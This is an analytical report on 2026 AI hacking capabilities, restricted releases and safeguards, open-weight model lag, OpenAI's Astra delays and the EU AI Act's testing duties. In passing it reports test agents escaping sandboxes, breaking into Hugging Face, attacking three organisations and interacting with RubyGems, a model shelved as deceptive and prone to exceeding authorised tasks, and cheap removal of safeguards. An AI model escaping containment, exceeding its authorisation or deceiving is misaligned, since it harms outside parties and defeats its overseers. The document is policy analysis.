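These examples are the company's own selection of its model's best work, but a government institute, AISI, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

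### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

By 2 June, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

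The 10,000 figure counts flaws that partners found, and attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone fixes it. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted this in April. Developers have to confirm each flaw, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and get it to users, while an attacker needs only one way in. Chmura expected the restricted release to give well-resourced organisations only a temporary advantage, because Anthropic estimated that the defensive work might take years while AI was advancing within months.

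The project also reached few defenders directly. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind, and about 200 organisations had been offered this one. These figures somewhat understate the project's reach, since many partners maintain widely used software. A fix to Linux, for example, protects any hospital that installs it, whether or not the hospital is part of Project Glasswing.

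### How large the jump was

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking benchmarks, and its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and considered finding a flaw separately from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The ranges overlap, but the two models clearly differed on the newer and harder benchmarks.

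Part of the dispute arose because people tested different versions. Some early results were for an unfinished Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and the version that partners received in April was much stronger. In its first evaluation, AISI reported that the model could not complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. A company that relied on tests of the unfinished version would have underestimated the model it was about to release.

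The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the severe vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE sells AI security tools, and recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a huge program.

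The maintainers of curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data, provided a more independent test. Other AI tools had reportedly scanned curl before. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding flaws than those tools. However, curl is only one project, and it has unusually few flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

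Withholding Claude Mythos Preview deserves credit for keeping a new ability to build exploits from attackers. It may deserve less credit for the flaws found, because much of that search may have depended on money, and Anthropic could have paid for a search with Opus 4.6 without withholding anything. Only running that search on the same code would show how many of the 10,000 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found.

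### General release, and an order to stop

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

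The safeguards can't have been built in that week, because Anthropic says its own teams, AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past them in the weeks before the launch. Perhaps the last tests went well, but Anthropic may also have settled for less than it had described on 2 June, since it said at the launch that someone would probably find a way to bypass the safeguards broadly. It relied on making such methods hard to develop and on watching for them, and began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate.

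The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. For attackers the wait was longer, by however long the safeguards held.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

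The reason for the order is less certain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but that the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass.

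If Anthropic is right, cutting off access denied attackers nothing new about those particular flaws. But this account comes from the company that received the order, and one demonstration shows only the minimum that a bypass can do. A government could reasonably worry that someone more skilled would get more from the same method. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that applying the order's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

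On 16 June, four days after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. Foreign users who had lost Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 freely, though it was a weaker replacement, only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The order could slow only what American companies offered. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the administration was still debating how to release the two Anthropic models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans for "cutting each other off left and right".

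The restrictions also affected defenders. One security researcher told Axios that they used the leading models to anticipate attacks, and worried that limits on American systems would make this harder as Chinese models improved. Users complained that even Fable 5's ordinary safeguards blocked too much. In October Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals three levels of less restricted access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

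### The lag between open and closed models

AISI's July 2026 study is the most direct measurement of how long open-weight models had been taking to match closed ones at hacking. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, chiefly The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

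| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **70 short tasks** | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| **The Last Ones** | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| **Cost of a full network run** | About $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $1.19, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
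| **Cost per task that both models always solved** | $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on that test. The older range comes from internal tests, and the study gives no scores for them.

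AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. The second would be more worrying because better general training could fix it, as Z.ai's later work on GLM-5.3 suggests.

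Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The costs are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

For some attacks, the price difference could matter as much as the lag. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. A criminal who needs only those easier tasks done, against thousands of targets, would prefer the cheaper model even though its abilities lag behind. The comparison doesn't cover harder tasks, which a cheap model may fail no matter how many times someone runs it.

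#### Preparation time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers catch up. But Project Glasswing gave that access to only about 50 organisations at first. In those first weeks, everyone else could prepare only by installing those organisations' fixes and doing ordinary security work, such as limiting who can log in to which systems. Releasing Fable 5 widely let more people prepare, although its filters blocked some work they would have wanted to do.

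The preparation time for a particular model can also differ greatly from the measured lag, which looks backwards. If *C* is the best closed ability at a given time and *O* the best open ability, the lag *L* at time *t* satisfies

*C*(*t* − *L*) = *O*(*t*)

The preparation time *P* for today's best closed model satisfies

*O*(*t* + *P*) = *C*(*t*)

*L* and *P* are equal if open and closed models improve at the same steady rate. If each gains 10 points a month and the open models are 50 points behind, *L* and *P* are both five months. If a new closed model then adds 70 points overnight, *L* does not change, because today's best open model still matches the closed models of five months ago. But the open models are now 120 points behind, and at 10 points a month they will take a year to catch up.

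AISI was in this position in July. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before the jumps of April, so AISI could not use its lag to estimate how long an open model would need to match Mythos Preview, and it was right not to try. The rate of progress can also change. In the example, seventy points are seven months of progress, about as far ahead of the trend as Epoch AI put Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the example implied an open-weight match around April 2027.

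Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, and the model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 came from only one company, but an attacker needs only one set of free weights. The restriction therefore kept this ability out of general circulation for about 20 weeks. That is a useful period for a browser maker with a large security team, but a short one for a water company that updates its control software once a year.

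### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's safety framework still covered hacking, and in August it affected a model that was not yet finished. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion.

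OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and expanded its testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. OpenAI still intended to release the model.

An inconclusive result was enough to trigger these measures, as it should be under a cautious if-then promise. OpenAI had treated uncertainty the opposite way in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. By August the company had more reason for caution, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. A source told Axios that this incident had begun a wider change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. According to OpenAI, Astra was not involved in the incident (Fortune, 2026).

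Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of hacking. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview but had not said it was slowing the model's development. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge.

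After further tests, OpenAI said on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still expected to release a version to the public soon, with the strongest hacking functions restricted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

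In the 25 days between OpenAI's first warning and its plan for release, the company went from saying it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold to concluding that it had. This changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it, which is consistent with the framework's requirement for stronger safeguards at this level. The protection therefore depends much more on how well the restrictions work than on the 25 days. The restrictions do cover capabilities that an attacker can't simply download, since GPT-6 Astra did far better than the downloadable GLM-5.3 in Irregular's tests that autumn.

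#### A model shelved for a different reason

OpenAI also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

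The argument about the next-best model works differently here, because an attacker who is denied a capable hacking model can look for a substitute, while a customer whose AI agent deletes files without permission never wanted an agent that does so. The availability of rival products doesn't make that damage less likely. If OpenAI's customers kept using an older and better-behaved model in October, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected them fully, whatever other companies offered. It did much less for anyone who switched to a worse model from another company. Withholding a deceptive model is also an easier decision for a company, because customers don't want to buy one, whereas many would pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws.

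### Anthropic delays its next model

The last delay of the year affected a model that had not yet been trained. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. His essay followed one from September that called for slower AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

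Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

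The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks while its research and development continue. Researchers can run smaller experiments and improve their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have in November. If the improvements make up for 40 of the 42 lost days, the company reaches a given level of ability two days late. Stopping the research as well would cause a much longer delay.

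The delay may be somewhat longer than estimated. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, capabilities research will slow slightly, whereas the estimate assumes it will continue at its old pace.

The same group expects a larger effect from a measure that sounds smaller, Anthropic's experimental plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new model, and it slows research directly because AI now does part of the research.

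Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. They say the delay would be this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures are not independent support for Lifland's. Lifland also favours a much longer international slowdown, so he has reason to stress how little a short one achieves, though he welcomes the 14-day rule.

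Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can use up much of a company's lead of a few months over its rivals, even if dangerous AI arrives only two or three days later. That figure also leaves out the benefit of the security work Anthropic said it wanted the time for. The work might prevent the theft of its next model's weights, which a thief could run without filters or monitoring, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

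## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to test, and whom it reaches

Developers ran most of the tests described so far by choice. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of sufficiently powerful models to test them since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later. It is the strongest legal requirement to test models now in force, and it covers open-weight models and companies outside Europe. But it applies only to those who put models on the market, and many people who make models more dangerous never do so, or do so on too small a scale for the law to cover them.

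### Which models the duty covers

The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. The duty to test for severe harm applies only to those "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

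Training operations are easy to count but only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. GLM-5.3, for example, uses about 40 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, training such a model would cross the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens. A developer that trained on fewer tokens could stay below the threshold, even if the model came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks. The Commission could still designate the model, but the duties would start only when it notified the company. If the weights were already public, people would have copied them by then.

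A developer whose model is above the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. That rule is sensible, especially for open-weight models. The comparison with the most advanced models is harder to defend, because the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A model that would have counted as posing systemic risk in spring might not count in autumn, although it could do just as much damage.

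Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, such as preparing technical documents for regulators. Lawmakers reasoned that publishing a model's weights, design and instructions already makes it fairly transparent. But published weights don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk.

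### What the tests have to include

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

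Signatories promise to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the misusers in their own risk scenarios could, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the methods. The Code also generally counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of "the model", so a company that measured only how often its finished model refused would fall short. Signatories must also check how well their safeguards survive attacks such as fine-tuning, and make them robust enough for the way they plan to distribute the model. Read strictly, this is very demanding for open weights, because refusal training that someone can remove for $1,200 seems unlikely to be robust enough for a dangerous model that anyone can download.

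However, each company writes its own scenarios, so it has a lot of influence over which misusers it has to match. The Code describes the thieves who might steal a model's weights as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Its rule on elicitation has no such figures. A company that imagined only amateurs could do much less than OpenAI did for gpt-oss, when it assumed an adversary with a seven-figure budget.

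Because a test may miss something, the Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around. It suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of test, whereas OpenAI reportedly gave some testers of o3 less than a week. It also calls for enough engineering time to find software faults that lower a score, such as the settings that made GLM-5.3 look worse than its predecessor in tests in Japan.

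Signatories must also bring in independent outside testers, unless they search early and find nobody qualified or their model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed through the same process, and the company must know a good deal about how it works. It doesn't qualify if there are reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable. A company therefore can't simply point to a careless rival, as it could under some of the competitor clauses.

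A company that follows the Code may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or make it safer and assess it again. Before the model goes on the market, the company sends a report with its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and doesn't need the AI Office's approval. In this respect the Code resembles earlier company promises, except that a regulator sees the reasoning and can challenge it.

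#### Signatories and refusals

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, also included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer of leading models was on the list. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign.

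Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the Code. Companies that do not sign have to explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. For signatories, the Commission checks mainly whether they follow the Code, and it may count that in their favour when it sets a fine. But signing is weak evidence of good testing. Mistral signed, and a year later it received an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index.

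### Powers and fines

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

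A fine of that size could change a company's decision. In the earlier game between two companies, both tested once the expected penalty rose above $30 million. Even if the Commission caught only one violation in ten, a €600 million fine would mean an expected penalty of €60 million. But the Commission may never impose the maximum, and it has to notice the violation first. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

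### European and American developers

The law is easiest to enforce against a company that sells a closed model in Europe, because the Commission can threaten the company's European revenue and the company can switch the service off. If the company skips its tests, the Commission can demand access, run its own tests and order the model off the market. The same duties apply to a European or American company that publishes its model's weights, though a recall would achieve much less.

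The first serious use of these powers concerns two accidents during tests. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the other, Anthropic said, a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

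According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can act against a model before its release, since the Act is built around products entering a market. The Commission, however, argues that the duties last from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement.

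The facts of each case may matter more than the general argument. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol when the incident happened, the research exemption looks like a weak defence, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life. The defence would be stronger for a model that OpenAI had never made available outside the company.

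If a ruling found that the Act doesn't cover models in testing, the law would require a company to test how well its model can hack, but would hardly apply if the model escaped and hacked someone during the test. Signatories to the Code are asked to isolate their models, for example in sandboxes, but the Code is a voluntary way of meeting duties that might not yet apply.

Companies have also been slow to report such accidents. Soares writes that, by the Commission's account, OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site for sharing software. The Commission could not yet issue fines at the time. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says a company facing market restrictions can reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model, which does little to prevent the next incident.

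### Chinese developers whose weights Europeans can download

On paper, a Chinese company has the same duty. The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market in the course of business, wherever they are based and even if the model is free. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market, and holds the developer responsible, not the repository. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, and the open-source exemption from this rule doesn't cover systemic-risk models.

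Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, 26 days after the Commission gained its powers. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, Z.ai had to test it before release. The model card gives no results for an altered version, but that does not prove a violation, because the report a company sends the AI Office is a separate document and a company that hasn't signed the Code can show compliance in other ways.

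In such a case, the Commission could download the weights and test them without the company's help, but enforcement would be much harder. It could order the company to take down its own files and stop serving European customers, but it could not recall copies of the weights. It could also impose a fine, but might struggle to collect it from a company with few assets in Europe. The main pressure would come from European customers, who may not want to build a business on a model that regulators have ordered off the market. Z.ai seems to care about large customers, since it wrote a clause of its GLM-5.3 licence specifically for them.

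Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an October speech that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin, the requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen did not name the companies in the speech, so it is unclear whether they included Z.ai or Moonshot.

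A foreign developer can also avoid the duty by clearly excluding the EU when it releases the model. If a European company then builds the model into a product, the Commission regards that company as the provider, with the provider's duties. The company is badly placed to carry them out because it did not train the model and may know little about the training data or earlier tests. A licence that excludes the EU also does not stop anyone there from downloading the weights, and an attacker has no reason to obey it.

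### Companies that fine-tune someone else's model

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission says in its guidelines that this happens only when the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original model poses systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing its training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

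For a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, the line is therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose that a modifier rents data-centre chips at $2 an hour and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the theoretical peak of an H100. One million dollars buys 500,000 hours, or 1.8 billion seconds, and so

1.8 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is a little over a fifth of the threshold. The table shows other budgets, and how the threshold changes for a model that took ten times as much training.

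| Spent on computing | Operations | Share of the line, original trained with 10²⁵ | Share of the line, original trained with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1,200** | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| **$1 million** | 7.2 × 10²³ | 22% | 2% |
| **$4.6 million** | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% | 10% |
| **$46 million** | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,000% | 100% |

These figures depend on the price and speed of the chips. The Commission's worked example assumes that chips run at half their peak speed, which would lower the cost of reaching the first threshold from $4.6 million to about $3.7 million. The figures also exclude the cost of data and salaries. A modifier who uses an AI model to generate private training data may also have to count the computing used to generate it, including any data the modifier discards.

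The first row is roughly the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, if all the money goes on computing. Someone could do this more than 3,000 times before reaching the threshold for even the smaller model. Restoring the biology that researchers had filtered out of the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50. Computing is a poor measure of changes that mainly remove protections, though it suits changes that make a model more capable in general, which take a great deal of training.

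The Commission could still act against someone who sells stripped models in Europe, such as the company that offers them for $20 a month. The amount of computing used to modify a model is only an indicative criterion, and removing every refusal arguably changes a model's systemic risk significantly. If the Commission took that view, the seller would have to notify it, test the model and reduce the risk, and could face a fine or an order to withdraw the model from the market. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third line almost as a rule and reassures companies that most fine-tuning falls below it. Neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A hobbyist who uploads a stripped copy for free may not be acting in the course of business.

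The rule also treats the same training differently depending on who does it. When a developer trains its own model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the developer must keep assessing its risks. Z.ai more than doubled its base model's score on ExploitBench between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so if that base model is classed as posing systemic risk, Z.ai had to assess the change. Another company that did the same training on the published weights, using less than a third of the original compute, would probably have no obligations to the AI Office.

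There is a reasonable case for the one-third line. Thousands of companies adapt models for ordinary purposes, and most could not afford to test for biological weapons risk. The original developer knows the model best and can test it once for everyone. The Commission justifies duties for the largest modifications partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee their effect on risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effect of smaller ones.

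If so, the original developer's tests should cover those smaller changes, including stripped safeguards and specialised training in hacking. For the smallest model that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, the developer would have to imitate an adversary who spends up to about $4.6 million on computing, which is close to what OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. The guidelines don't require this, and few open-weight developers have reported such a test. But unless the original developer has to run one, nobody would have a clear duty to find out what a moderately funded modifier could do.

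### Criminals

A criminal who downloads a model, trains it privately and uses it to hack a hospital has not put a model on the market, so the Act's duty to test doesn't apply, however much computing power the criminal uses. Hacking the hospital is already a crime, but the police have to find the criminal, and a capability test would not help them do that.

Like any law on testing, the Act affects criminals only through what other people release, because someone who intends to commit a serious crime will not report the risks first. It may lead a developer to put better safeguards on a dangerous closed model, or to delay publishing a model's weights. It can do little about weights that are already public.

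### Testing laws in the United States

American laws require disclosure more than particular tests. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their published safety frameworks and requires them to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A company that promises careful tests has to run them, but it can promise less, because the law has no equivalent of the Code's rule that tests must match what misusers could do. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law, takes a similar approach. California's maximum fine is also far below the EU's.

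The White House's review scheme is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models took effect much faster than an EU investigation could. But Anthropic said the letter containing the order gave no details, so other developers could not have learned what to test from it.

A ban on open-weight models, which Nathan Lambert argued against in October, would go further than any of these laws. It could stop American companies from publishing or hosting weights, but it would not remove GLM-5.3 from the computers of people who already have it, and defenders who obey the law would lose the model.

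### Do the duties only burden the careful?

A common objection to duties like the EU's is that they place the greatest burden on the companies that obey them. A careful developer pays for outside testers, spends weeks on elicitation and may delay a release. Meanwhile, criminals ignore the law, and attackers can still use a model whose weights a careless developer has published from abroad. On this view, the Act could even make matters worse by shifting customers to the companies that test least.

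This describes well what the law can't do about criminals, but it overlooks competition between companies. A company that wants to sell in Europe can't gain much by skipping tests if it expects to be caught and fined more than it saved. Its rivals then no longer have to worry that testing will put them behind. Anthropic said it could not keep its promise to pause while competitors carried on. A duty that binds all of them answers part of that complaint and would help a company that wants to test properly but fears being the only one.

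The reply works only for companies that value European customers enough to stay, and only if enforcement is credible. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office the political backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. A regulator that acts several weeks after a release can still make a closed model safer, but with an open-weight model it has to act before the weights are public.
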